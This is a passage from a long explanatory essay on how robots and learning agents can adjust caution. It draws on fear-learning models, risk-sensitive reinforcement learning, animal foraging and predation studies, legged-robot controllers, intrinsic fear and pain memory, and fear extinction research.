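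If uncertainty strengthens fear, people should have wrongly withdrawn more often in the first half, and this bias should have shrunk as outcomes became more predictable. People preferred to touch the jellyfish overall, and the direct measures showed no significant fall in bias in either choices (*p* = 0.76) or reaction times (*p* = 0.15).

The support comes from fitting models to the choices. Mahajan and colleagues scored each model by an estimate of how well it would predict data left out of the fit:

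| Model | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Instrumental learning only | 8,201.5 |
| With a constant preference for touching or withdrawing | 7,960.0 |
| With that preference and a fixed weight on fear | 7,947.8 |
| With that preference and a flexible weight on fear | 7,863.8 |

Making the weight flexible improved the score by 84, while adding fixed fear improved it by 12. Models that also covered reaction times ranked in the same order. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the null results to noise, since the direct measures cannot distinguish fearful withdrawals from random ones. Skin conductance might have given independent evidence of fear, but movement spoiled the recordings.

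Uncertainty also only fell during the experiment. A bias that faded with practice or boredom would have produced a similar decline, so the result does not show that uncertainty was the cause. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would include cues whose outcomes become less certain.

Other studies have also found a gap between models and behaviour. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, proposed that Pavlovian responses gain influence when people have little control over outcomes, and found a stronger bias towards approaching reward cues then. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making* reports only partial support for this idea, because low control changed the fitted Pavlovian parameter as expected but not the direct index of behaviour.

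People can also stay afraid when nothing bad happens. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics*, volunteers gave up rewards to avoid a cue they associated with shocks. Their avoidance declined over 324 trials without shocks but was still strong at the end. Human behaviour is therefore a weak guide to how fast a robot's caution should fade.

### From pessimism to optimism

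In *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) relax caution without a fear learner. Their agent keeps a range of plausible values for what follows each action and plans with one value from that range, set by its quantile level. If the plausible values are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally likely, an agent at quantile level 0.2 plans as if the value were 2, and one at 0.9 plans as if it were 9. The agent is therefore pessimistic about what it does not know at low levels and optimistic at high ones.

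The level depends on the planning round *k* and on *r*, the number of times the agent has tried an action in a given state divided by the average for all actions and states:

level = max(1 − *c* × *r* × ln(2*k*)/√*k*, floor)

With a sensitivity *c* of 1 and a floor of 0.2, the levels are:

| Round | Action tried a tenth as often as average | Average action | Action tried three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
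| 10 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Song and colleagues prove that the distortion from any fixed level shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth. This distortion comes only from ignorance, whereas surprise in Mahajan and colleagues' model combines ignorance and chance, which is why their agent stayed fearful in a grid it knew well.

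In RiverSwim, a chain of states has a small reward at the near end and a much larger one at the far end. With ten states, agents with fixed levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start, while the adaptive agent explored to the far end. In a second task, a shortcut dropped the agent into a hole 70% or 90% of the time. The adaptive agent lost less reward while learning than a standard method that plans with one randomly chosen plausible model. Among the fixed levels, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but the more pessimistic 0.1 sometimes did worse than 0.3.

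Falling into the hole in that task only delayed the agent, which had a 20% chance of climbing out at each step and so needed five steps on average. Song and colleagues state that their work deals with risk from limited data rather than dangers in the environment, so it is not about safe exploration. The schedule makes the agent most optimistic about the actions it has tried least. That helps it find a distant reward, but it could send a robot into an unlit stairwell. Capping the level at 0.5 would remove the optimism, but the agent fixed at 0.5 never got far along the chain of ten. A designer could instead reserve optimism for places the robot can inspect from a safe distance.

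### A predictable hazard can still be severe

Surprise measures how wrong a prediction was, not how bad the outcome was. Take the room where damage costs 1,000, and let *p* be the chance of damage per visit. Once the robot has learned the average outcome, a safe visit turns out better than predicted by 1,000*p*, and a damaging visit turns out worse by 1,000(1 − *p*). The average surprise is therefore 2,000*p*(1 − *p*):

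| Chance of damage per visit | Average loss | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.95 | 950 | 95 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |

A room that damages the robot on 19 visits out of 20 is no more surprising than one that damages it on one visit in 20. If damage is certain, there is no surprise and ω falls to zero, so *V*_*p* still records the harm but no longer affects the choice. The instrumental learner alone then determines the choice, and it favors entering the room for any reward above 1,000. The T-maze result does not resolve this objection, because the agents in that experiment had fixed weights.

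Mahajan and colleagues tested a flexible agent in a grid without random moves, where a predator followed a regular route and killed the agent on contact. They found settings that worked well, but dying also ended the agent's chance of reaching the goal, so the instrumental learner had good reason to avoid the predator even without fear.

Control might be a better guide than surprise in such cases. If a stretch of floor tips the robot over no matter what it does, the fall is predictable but uncontrollable. A rule based on surprise would relax the Pavlovian response, while Dorfman and Gershman's theory would keep it dominant. Mahajan and colleagues themselves cite later work suggesting that controllability, not predictability, may determine which system dominates.

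Surprise also stays low when a robot has merely been lucky. If a room has a hazard of 0.005 per visit, most robots would still be unharmed after 100 visits. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a low average error in one-step predictions cannot establish safety, and suggests comparing a model's uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar scenes with its uncertainty just before a violation. If ω is higher near a new cardboard box than at the top of a staircase, it is responding to novelty rather than danger. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that the model may also leave out the dangerous outcome altogether. For example, if a robot's model contains no staircases, its surprise will stay low all the way to the top step.

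A designer can avoid much of this problem by making sure that falling uncertainty relaxes only the caution that was added to account for ignorance. A Lagrange multiplier rises whenever harm exceeds the budget, however predictable the harm is. In SOOPER, more data can remove the uncertainty penalty but not the predicted cost. Even if there were no uncertainty that passing the obstacle would add 12 to the 6 already used by the car in the earlier example, the total of 18 would still exceed its budget of 15, and the prior policy would take over.

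## Changing the threshold with need, distance and terrain

As a robot learns, it can relax any caution that was due only to ignorance. The hazard that remains may be worth accepting at some times and not at others. For example, a robot has more reason to cross a wet floor to reach a charger when its battery is nearly flat than when it is full. Animals make similar adjustments from day to day. *Behavioral decisions made under the risk of predation* (Lima and Dill, 1990) reviewed growing evidence that animals can assess their risk of being eaten and change it through their behavior. Nonacs and Blumstein (2010) distinguish such flexible decisions, such as where and how long to forage, from fixed tendencies like boldness or shyness.

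### What food is worth and what there is to lose

Suppose an animal's chance of surviving to breed is *V*₀ if it stays in its shelter and *V*₁ if it goes out and gets a meal, and the trip kills it with probability μ. Going out is the better choice when (1 − μ)*V*₁ is greater than *V*₀, or

μ < (*V*₁ − *V*₀)/*V*₁

This is the same as the *v*/*L* rule for a robot that maximises its average reward. The numerator is what the meal is worth now, and the denominator is what the animal loses if it dies. Some invented numbers show how each affects the threshold:

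| Animal | *V*₀ | *V*₁ | Highest acceptable chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well fed, good prospects | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Same gain from the meal, poor prospects | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Starving | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Ecologists have separate names for the two effects. Under the *needs-based* explanation, a hungry animal should accept more danger because it gains more from food. Under the *asset protection principle*, an animal with better prospects should accept less danger because it has more to lose. The principle also predicts that long-lived species will take fewer risks. Bach's players grew more cautious as they accumulated tokens, which is consistent with the principle.

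A third idea, the *state-dependent safety hypothesis*, can reverse the prediction. A well-fed animal may be faster or stronger, so the same trip is less dangerous for it. If the trip carries a 0.01 chance of death for the well-fed animal in the table and a 0.1 chance for the weak one with poor prospects, only the well-fed animal should go. An observer would call the well-fed animal bolder, even though its risk threshold is lower.

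Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, in *Poor nutritional condition promotes high-risk behaviours*, tested these ideas by combining 126 studies that changed animals' diets and then measured their responses to predators, new objects or unfamiliar places. Animals in poorer condition took about 26% more risk on average (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%). The researchers had expected the opposite in tests of responses to predators, because of state-dependent safety, but according to Lichtgedanken's *Hunger encourages risk taking*, hunger increased risk-taking in virtually all the behaviours they studied.

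The size of the effect varied a lot between studies, depending on the type of test and the animal's age when its diet changed. The 26% is also a ratio of behavioural scores, and an animal that spends 26% more time in the open has not necessarily accepted a 26% higher chance of death. The figure therefore supports the direction of the rule, but a designer can't use it directly to set a threshold.

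### Feeding between dangers

The timing of danger matters as well as its level. The *risk allocation hypothesis*, which Steven Lima and Peter Bednekoff proposed in 1999, starts from the fact that an animal has to eat eventually. Suppose it needs four hours of feeding in a ten-hour day. If predators are around for two of those hours, it can hide for both and feed during the other eight. If they are around for eight hours, it has to feed during both safe hours and two of the dangerous ones. More frequent danger therefore makes the animal feed harder when it is safe and defend itself less when predators are around.

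Studies of cichlid fish support this prediction. *Risk Allocation in Anti-Predator Behavior* (2010) reports that fish with a history of frequent high risk hid less, or cut their activity less, when danger came again. However, fish that repeatedly sense danger without being attacked might stop reacting to it, which would look the same. The evidence was also fairly new. *The paradox of risk allocation* (Ferrari, Sih and Chivers, 2009) notes that many studies had examined how prey respond to high risk, but until recently few had examined the timing of that risk.

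The scheduling is the useful part for a robot. A warehouse robot that can choose its hours should do its floor work when the forklifts are parked. Weaker defence when danger is frequent makes sense only if the work has to be done that day. This is true of an animal, which can't put off eating for a week, but a robot's owner can often postpone a delivery.

### Hungry flies and the smell of food

A hungry animal gains nothing from taking risks where there is no food. *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* (Bodas, Demirci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hunger makes fruit flies bolder in general or only when food is within reach. Each fly had five minutes in a 12-centimetre channel. To reach the far end, it had to cross a grid that gave it a one-second shock every two seconds. In some trials the far end held yeast-rich food, which the fly could smell before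 it stepped onto the grid.

At 75 volts, about 70% of flies starved for 24 hours crossed the grid to the food, most of them in the first two and a half minutes. Only a small fraction of fed flies crossed. Without food in the channel, starved flies avoided the grid much as fed flies did. Each group had 28 or 29 flies.

The researchers traced part of the mechanism to a small group of neurons called FB2B, which respond to shock. Flies with these neurons silenced crossed more readily, whether or not they were hungry or could smell food. Hunger alone did not change the neurons' response to shock, but hunger and the smell of food together strongly reduced it. Activating hunger-signalling neurons in fed flies also made them cross, but only when they could smell food.

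The 70% figure may overstate how bold hungry flies are, because Bodas and colleagues excluded any fly that stayed motionless at the entrance for the whole trial. They tested only males. Some fed flies crossed at medium voltages even with no food present, so hunger was not the only motive.

A designer can get the same pattern without copying the circuit, by multiplying need by the chance that the goal is there. Suppose a charger lies beyond a stretch of wet floor, and damage costs the robot 1,000. Charging is worth 5 to a robot with a nearly full battery and 40 to one that is nearly flat. The threshold is then the chance of finding a working charger, times the value of charging, divided by 1,000:

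| | Charger 90% likely | Charger 5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Battery nearly full | 0.0045 | 0.00025 |
| Battery nearly flat | 0.036 | 0.002 |

If the wet floor has a hazard of 0.01, the robot crosses only when its battery is nearly flat and the charger is probably there. A simpler rule that added 0.03 to the threshold whenever the battery was low would also send the robot across when the charger probably isn't there. The threshold should therefore rise with need only where taking the risk is likely to meet that need.

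### How caution falls with distance

Prey must also decide how close to let a predator come. In a model that Ronald Ydenberg and Lawrence Dill published in 1986, an animal should keep feeding until the danger of staying, which rises as the predator approaches, outweighs the loss from leaving the food. It should therefore let the predator come closer when the food is better.

Howlett, Simmons and colleagues (2026), in *The diminishing returns of distance*, measured how the disadvantage of being near a predator changes with distance. Forty adults played a farmer on a five-by-five grid of fields. On each one-second turn, they stayed put or moved one field, then harvested the field they ended on. A wolf moved at the same time, tending to move towards the farmer in eight of the 18 games and moving at random in another eight. In the other two, it stayed still. If the wolf caught the farmer, the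 player lost all the points from that game. This happened about four times per person.

The researchers modelled how attractive each move was as

*U* = β × (richness of the field) + *a*/(*d* + *c*)^ρ

where *d* is the distance from the wolf after the move. The first term draws the player towards rich fields. The second is a penalty, because *a* is negative, and it shrinks with distance. A larger ρ makes the penalty fall off faster. The averages across players were β = 5.40, *a* = −61.70 and ρ = 0.99, and *c* was 1.73 for the whole group.

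With these average values, the penalty is about 22.8 at one square from the wolf, 16.8 at two and 13.2 at three. Moving from one square away to two lowers the penalty by 6.1, while moving from seven to eight lowers it by only 0.7. Given the randomness the model estimated in people's choices, a player choosing between two equally rich fields is about 3.2 times as likely to pick one two squares from the wolf as one a single square away, but only about 1.15 times as likely to pick one eight squares away as one seven squares away.

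The curve predicted choices better than a straight line, scoring 41,866.5 against 42,725.6 on a measure where lower is better. Howlett and colleagues compared only these two shapes, so another curve that flattens with distance might fit as well. Players with a larger ρ were caught less often and scored higher. Players who reported more anxious arousal tended to have a smaller ρ, meaning a distant wolf bothered them nearly as much as a close one, but this was an exploratory result in a small sample.

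In this game the wolf could catch a player on the next turn only from one or two squares away. The penalty beyond that distance must therefore reflect the risk of being caught on later turns, even though the model looks only one move ahead. The stakes were also low, since players were playing for virtual points.

The general shape is still useful for a robot near a moving hazard. An extra metre of distance from a forklift matters a great deal at two metres and very little at 20, whereas Miller's straight avoidance line would give that metre the same value at both distances. The robot's curve should be based on its braking distance and the forklift's speed. For a fixed hazard such as a stairwell, the risk drops to almost nothing once the robot has room to stop, so a penalty with a long tail would only keep it out of useful floor space.

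### Robots that trade energy against danger

*Should I Stay or Should I Go* (Gabora, 1992) describes Wanderer, a program that simulates an animal with two competing drives. Hunger increases exploration and fear of predators reduces it, and Wanderer explores only when its hunger is stronger than its fear. The fear fades with time, but more slowly after each encounter with a predator.

In a run with many predators and no food, Wanderer stopped exploring after the third encounter. The risk allocation hypothesis predicts nearly the opposite, since an animal in constant danger still has to eat. Wanderer also learned to associate harmless features with predators and had no way to unlearn them. In one run it came to fear rocks, trees and the sun, and stopped moving.

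In *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model*, Girard, Filliat and colleagues gave a simulated rat-like robot a choice between two food sources. The nearer one lay beyond a dangerous area, and the route to the other was longer but safe. With its fear level fixed at 0.2, the robot took the dangerous route in 2 of 20 runs when its food store was half full and in 13 of 20 when the store was a tenth full.

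The robot probably faced no emergency when it took the dangerous route, although Girard and colleagues regard this as adaptive risk-taking in an emergency. The robot kept its food store separate from the energy it used to move. It took the dangerous route because its food store was low, but its usable energy was full in both conditions, and a full load lasts 33 minutes. The arena measured 10 by 6 metres and the robot moved at 40 centimetres a second, so even a 20-metre detour would have taken under a minute.

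A better measure of need is whether the robot can still reach the safe option. If the detour uses 3% of the battery and 10% remains, the low battery is no reason to take the short cut. Need should raise the threshold only when waiting or going round would fail. Fear was also just one weight among several in this model, so a strong enough need could outweigh it at any level of danger.

### Caution on uncertain ground

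Terrain can change how cautious a robot should be within a single step. Zhang, Shu and Mo (2026), in *SafeMind*, describe a controller for four-legged robots that becomes more careful when it is less sure of its footing. It keeps a safety margin, which is positive while the robot is safe, and allows only movements that satisfy

expected change in margin ≥ κ × uncertainty − rate × margin

Here the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the change, and κ is the weight given to it. Suppose the margin is 0.2, the rate is 2 per second and the uncertainty is 0.1. The margin may then shrink by up to 0.28 per second with κ = 1.21 and by up to 0.15 per second with κ = 2.48. With κ = 4.83, it has to grow.

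These values of κ come from the researchers' simulations, in which the controller adjusted κ as the ground changed:

| Change of terrain | Average κ | Peak κ |
|---|---|---|
| Flat to slippery | 2.48 | 4.83 |
| Soft to rubble | 3.07 | 5.14 |
| Rubble to gap | 2.81 | 4.55 |
| Gap to flat | 1.21 | 2.19 |

On uncertain ground, κ rose within a few control cycles (five milliseconds each at the controller's usual speed) and then declined more slowly. Zhang and colleagues give no rate for the decline, and elsewhere they describe the return to normal as rapid. This asymmetry makes sense when a fall is far worse than a few seconds of slow walking. By contrast, the fear weight in Mahajan and colleagues' model averages surprise at the same rate whether surprise is rising or falling.

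How much the adjustment helped is less clear. The full controller was outside its safety limits for 0.58% of time steps, compared with 1.83% when its settings stayed at their nominal values and 5.92% when κ was zero. But another set of runs with κ fixed at 3.0 had the same 0.58% figure, energy use and tracking error, so a well-chosen constant did as well on average. The better argument for adjusting κ is faster recovery. Zhang and colleagues report that adaptation cut the robot's recovery time after a change of terrain or a disturbance by more than a third.

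On a real metal staircase, κ rose near the edge of each step, where reflections made the depth readings unreliable. If the sensors had measured the edges reliably, κ might not have risen, and only the safety margin would then have kept the robot from stepping off.

### Who bears the loss

In the foraging rule, *V*₀ and *V*₁ are both the animal's own prospects, so a starving animal that accepts a 0.67 chance of death for a meal is making a reasonable trade. But a robot that hurries through a crowded corridor because its battery is low puts other people at risk to meet its owner's need.

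Suppose the designer assigns a loss of 100,000 to injuring a bystander and uses the *v*/*L* rule, with a charger that is certain to work. When charging is worth 5, the robot accepts an injury risk of up to 0.00005 per trip. When it is worth 40, the robot accepts up to 0.0004. If somebody forgets to plug the robot in, and the value of charging rises from 5 to 40 as a result, the limit on the risk to people in the corridor becomes eight times higher. Assigning a larger loss to injuries would lower both limits, but the second would still be eight times the first.

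Asset protection causes a similar problem. A robot due for scrapping next week has little to lose, so the foraging rule lets it take more chances. That may be sensible when the robot can damage only itself, but people nearby still have just as much to lose.

The designer can avoid this by using two thresholds. The threshold for damage to the robot can change with need, as it does in animals, but the threshold for harm to people should be a ceiling that neither battery level nor lateness can raise. If that ceiling is an injury risk of 0.0001 per trip, the robot in the corridor refuses a trip with a risk of 0.0002 whether its battery is full or low. Terrain and distance can still make the robot more careful than the ceiling requires.

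Running out of charge is also less serious for a robot than starvation is for an animal. If a technician can fetch a stranded robot for 50, avoiding stranding is worth at most 50, so the robot should accept no more than a 0.05 chance of losing 1,000 to avoid it. The owner can reduce the problem further by making the robot turn back while it still has enough charge for the safe route.

A robot that stops in a fire exit endangers people, so the designer has to compare the risk from stopping with the risk from moving. A robot carrying a defibrillator may be right to go faster than usual, because somebody's life also depends on the delivery. That is a reason for an authorized person to set a different limit for emergencies in advance, but it doesn't justify letting the robot set the limit from its own estimate of urgency.

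SafeMind partly follows this approach. It treats torque limits, footing and collision avoidance as hard constraints that an instruction cannot override. In 20 trials with a human operator, the robot never breached the 1.5-metre distance it had been told to keep, while three other controllers breached it 6, 9 and 17 times. With only 20 trials, SafeMind's true breach rate could still be about one trial in seven. However, the 1.5-metre distance was an instruction, and SafeMind may relax instructed margins when they conflict with the robot's balance or footing. A designer who wants a fixed ceiling on risk to people would have to make that distance a hard constraint.

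A ceiling also works only if need cannot change the estimate the robot compares with it. In the hungry flies, the smell of food weakened the response of the shock-sensitive neurons themselves. If a low battery similarly reduced a robot's estimate of the chance of hitting someone from 0.0002 to 0.00005, the estimate would fall below a ceiling of 0.0001 without anyone having raised the ceiling. The part of the robot that estimates harm to people should therefore not receive battery level or deadlines as inputs.

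## Remembering harm that happens rarely

A limit on risk protects people only while the robot's estimates of harm stay accurate, and a learning robot can forget a danger by avoiding it. Suppose a robot learns from its latest 100,000 experiences and adds 1,000 a day. If it falls off a ledge once and then stays away, the fall drops out of its data after 100 days, and its training no longer discourages it from going back. A robot also can't learn by repetition to avoid harms it can't recover from, such as a fall that breaks it.

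### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this kind of forgetting in a simple game. A player on a hill earns more per turn the higher they stand, but falls off if they go too far. A deep Q-network, a standard learning algorithm at the time, soon learned to stop short of the edge, but with further training it drifted into always moving uphill and fell again. Training more often on the falls did not help, although additional bad experiences later helped Han and colleagues' agent.

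The remedy was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the chance *F* that a state will lead to catastrophe within a few steps. It keeps one store of dangerous states, taken from the last steps before each catastrophe, and another of safe states. Each update draws half its examples from each store, so dangerous states never become a tiny share of the data. The agent then subtracts λ*F* from the value it is learning. In the hill game, λ was 40 and the agent earned at most 1 per turn, so even a 10% chance of imminent catastrophe lowered that value by 4.

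All the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In a pole-balancing task, a model that predicted danger only five steps ahead sometimes detected it too late to keep the pole from falling, so Lipton and colleagues extended the range to 20 steps. In the video game Seaquest, the agent scored higher with a fear model but lost lives about as often as without one. The researchers suggest that it may have been trading lives for points.

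Intrinsic fear prevents repeated catastrophes, but only after the agent has experienced a few. Later researchers have tried giving the agent dangerous examples in advance, or having it remember smaller harms that come before a serious one.

### Learning a fatal danger from examples

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, comparing it to a parent warning a child. Their agent moved through a simulated street scene in which a fatal step ended the episode without any penalty, so the agent learned nothing about the danger from ordinary rewards. They gave a memory network 38 short sequences that approached the fatal step and 38 that did not. During training, the network compared the agent's last three views with these examples and penalised the agent when the views resembled the dangerous sequences.

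They also varied the level of resemblance needed to trigger the penalty. A low threshold should make the agent fearful of anything vaguely similar, and a high one should make it react only to close matches. Episodes lasted at most 150 steps:

| Setting | Average length of an episode | Average reward for reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 | 0 |
| Low threshold | 128.7 | 0.001 |
| Middle threshold | 135.4 | 0.000 |
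| High threshold | 108.0 | 0.001 |

Sanchez and colleagues describe these results inconsistently. They write in one place that the low threshold produced the longest episodes, and in another that the middle one did. Their figures match the second claim. They also report that the agent found the goal most often with the high threshold, but later write that too high a threshold makes the agent find it less often. Episodes were also shorter with the high threshold than with no fear at all.

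Their pseudocode raises a further doubt because it multiplies the network's output by the setting instead of using the setting as a threshold. Suppose the network gives a 0.5 probability that the agent is behaving dangerously. With a threshold, a setting of 0.25 triggers the penalty and a setting of 0.95 does not. With multiplication, the penalties are 0.125 and 0.475, so the agent receives a larger penalty under the "high" setting. If the experiments ran the program as printed, the text describes the labels incorrectly.

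The longer episodes at the low and middle settings suggest that a few dozen examples can discourage a fatal act the agent has never been punished for. But an agent that hides in a safe corner also lasts 150 steps, and none of these agents reached the goal regularly. A designer therefore can't use this experiment to decide where to set the trigger.

### A body that wears out once

Many harms build up gradually, so an agent may notice them before they become permanent. In *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, Maass (2026) asks how an agent can use such warnings when it has only one body and doesn't know how fast that body wears. (Nociception is the detection of damage to the body.) The main example is a simulated floor layer whose knees wear out from kneeling and whose "pain" is just a number. Some knees wear faster than others under the same work, and a worker can find out how fast their own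 wear only by wearing them.

Each simulated year has four steps:

1. The worker chooses the mix of jobs with the highest expected output, subject to a limit on remembered pain:
   Σ (share of the year spent on a job) × (remembered pain of that job) ≤ 0.38
2. The work wears the knee:
   new condition = old condition − (wear from the work)/(wear resistance)
3. The worker feels pain from the jobs they did. It is greater for jobs that load the knee more, and it increases as the knee wears. Jobs they did not do cause no pain.
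4. They record the pain and output of those jobs. Their memories of other jobs fade towards a starting value, which for pain is zero.

Maass derived the limit of 0.38 from mechanics, taking the pain of a fresh knee doing the usual mix of work and scaling it by how much more stress cartilage can bear before it starts to fail (4.4 megapascals, against a normal peak of 3.0). The career ends when the worker can no longer produce half of a healthy worker's output with any mix of jobs the knee still allows.

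Without memory, this limit has no effect. The worker plans each year before feeling that year's pain and has forgotten last year's, so every remembered pain is zero. The sum is therefore zero for any mix of jobs, which is always below 0.38.

A short memory causes a different problem. Suppose, more simply than in the model, that the worker picks one job a year. Laying floors produces 100 and has a pain of 0.6, carpet produces 90 with a pain of 0.5, and screed (the layer under a floor) produces 75 with a pain of 0.3:

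| Year | Remembers nothing | Remembers only last year | Remembers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floors | Floors | Floors |
| 2 | Floors | Carpet | Carpet |
| 3 | Floors | Floors | Screed |
| 4 | Floors | Carpet | Screed |

When a job causes pain, the worker moves to the best-paid job they have no painful memory of, which may be nearly as harmful. With a one-year memory, they return to laying floors once they forget how much it hurt. Only the worker who remembers both bad jobs reaches the gentler one and stays there.

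### What the memory was worth

Maass simulated 2,000 workers, running each one's career several times with different abilities:

| | Works until age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing, works at full effort | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels pain, remembers only the latest work | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels pain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Feels nothing, favours gentle work from the start | 61.5 | 34.4 |

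Feeling pain without lasting memory therefore added about one year, though this depended on how the program broke ties between equally good plans and may have been only half a year. Workers who felt pain but had no lasting memory of it went back to the heavy work 6.6 times in an average career, while workers with lasting memory never did. In a separate run, workers with no memory gained nothing from pain. Lasting memory lengthened the careers of 69.3% of workers and shortened none, though 23.1% of workers produced less in total.

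The last row of the table casts some doubt on the idea that a robot needs pain. Workers who knew from the start which jobs were gentle had the longest careers of the four groups, although they felt nothing. Another group that felt nothing started with a pessimistic estimate of each job's pain instead of zero. At one of the estimates tried, they produced 37.0 in a career as long as that of the workers with pain and memory. Maass doesn't consider either group a fair comparison because a new worker wouldn't have this knowledge. But a robot's manufacturer can often measure how much each task loads each joint, and could put those figures into the robot's prior.

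An outside rule can also remove the benefit. When Maass capped kneeling for everyone, as a workplace regulation might, pain and memory shortened the average career by about one year, and 43.6% of workers had shorter careers.

### When a pain signal helps a machine

The same approach gave very different results in three simulated types of machine. The figures are average months of service:

| | No signal | Always cautious | Current signal only | Signal and memory |
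|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot that lifts patients | 52 | 168 | 323 | 289 |
| Rover | 120 | 301 | 316 | 318 |
| Machines with a hidden defect | 75 | 86 | 76 | 100 or more |

For the care robot, the signal was very valuable, but memory took away 34 months. This robot knows how much each activity loads each motor, so it can use a reading from its motors to predict the harm from every activity, including ones it has not tried. It can therefore choose the gentlest activity without remembering anything, and memory only made it more protective than necessary.

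The rover's wear depended predictably on its load. Simply being cautious gave it most of the benefit, and the signal added about 15 months.

Memory mattered most for the machines with a hidden defect. Each could do eight kinds of work, one of which was dangerous for that particular machine, and it went out of service after its third incident. Every machine that remembered its first incident was still running when the simulation ended at 100 months. Agents that had to learn their behaviour through training lost more machines. The typical trained agent lost 15% of its machines when it had both the signal and memory, 55% without the signal, and 53% without memory. When training kept more randomness in the agent's choices, it lost 38% even with both.

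Agents trained with a different method lost no machines, even without the memory module. They could see their own previous action, so they could keep avoiding a task by checking that they had avoided it last time. Deleting an agent's stored memory of harm therefore may not end the avoidance.

Maass proves in a simplified model that a pain channel can help only if the individual can't predict the threat in advance, avoiding it sacrifices little, and ignoring it does great harm. The rover fails the first condition because it can predict the threat. The other two amount to a version of the earlier *v*/*L* rule, under which an agent should switch to gentler work if the value it gives up per job is less than the reduction in the chance of another accident multiplied by the loss from an accident. If a first accident shows that the hazard is 0.05 on the old task and 0.005 on another, and the loss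 from an accident is 1,000, the robot should switch if it gives up less than 45 per job. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that a pain channel will help, and all the evidence comes from simulation. Pain also can't warn a robot about a staircase before its first fall.

### Safe experience adds a second memory

A robot that remembers harm also needs a way to become less cautious when a place proves safe. The simple learning rule introduced earlier does this by overwriting its old estimate. Three falls took the robot's estimate for a staircase to −0.66, and ten harmless attempts would bring it back to −0.02. In *extinction*, an animal repeatedly meets a feared cue without harm and stops reacting to it. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic theory of animal learning, likewise treats this as unlearning. That idea is widely accepted to be wrong, according to *The computational nature of memory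 modification*.

The main evidence is that fear can return without the animal learning anything new about the cue. In *spontaneous recovery*, it returns with time. *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* reports that extinction suppressed fear only temporarily in rats tested 7 to 28 days after a first retention test. In *renewal*, fear returns when the animal meets the cue somewhere other than where extinction took place. In *reinstatement*, it returns after a new shock that the cue did not predict. In *Extinction-restraint intervention eradicates fear memory encoded in BLA engram cells*, mice that received three shocks without the cue after extinction froze more at the cue the next day than mice that received none.

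Hassell, Arellano Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal ensembles regulate circuit-induced relapse of extinguished fear*, looked for the two memories directly. They labelled cells in the rat hippocampus that were active while the animals learned to fear a tone. After extinction, reactivating those cells with a drug made the rats freeze more at the tone. In other rats, the researchers labelled cells active during recall of the extinction. Reactivating these cells reduced a relapse of fear caused by silencing a region of the thalamus. The groups were small (7 to 15 rats each), but the opposite effects are hard to explain if extinction had simply erased the fear.

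Ordinary safe experience usually leaves the fear memory in place, but the memory may not always stay intact. *How Fear Memory is Updated* describes findings that some fear cells may become extinction cells. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, mice explored a new arena two hours before a modified extinction session, and their fear did not return in any of the three ways. The restraint procedure in the 2026 mouse study may be another exception.

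For the agents trained by reinforcement learning, Maass uses a memory of this kind. One trace *P* holds the worst pain the agent has ever felt in a situation and never fades. A second trace *U* grows with safe visits and decays otherwise, and avoidance is a weighted difference between the two, kept between 0 and 1. Suppose an accident sets *P* to 0.8, both traces have a weight of 1, and *U* starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards 1 on each safe visit. It loses a tenth of its value in each period without a visit:

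| | Safety trace *U* | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| After the accident | 0 | 0.80 |
| After 5 safe visits | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| After 20 safe visits | 0.88 | 0 |
| After 10 further periods away | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| After 30 periods away | 0.04 | 0.76 |

The caution returns without a new accident, as in spontaneous recovery. An agent whose caution depended only on a running average of surprise, like Mahajan and colleagues' fear weight ω, would have no old memory to return to. The return makes sense if the place may have changed while the robot was away, but not if only time has passed.

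### Resetting an agent after a false alarm or a repair

Suppose a faulty sensor reports a violent collision that never happened. With a permanent trace like *P*, safe visits would hide the error without correcting it, and the robot would start avoiding the place again after a few months elsewhere. Unlike an animal, an engineer can find the false record and delete it. This is easier if the robot stores harm separately, as in Lipton and colleagues' danger store, because the engineer can remove the bad examples and retrain the fear model. The engineer would also have to check or retrain the policy, since it may have learned to avoid the place in the meantime.

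If the accident was real, deleting its record because of later safe visits would repeat the original problem. The safe visits should be recorded alongside it, with their conditions, such as whether the floor was dry. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* notes that in a new setting, where it is unclear whether a cue is safe, the threat memory tends to prevail over the safety memory. A designer could copy this by applying memories of harm to a wider range of situations than memories of safety, at least where an accident would be far worse than a delay.

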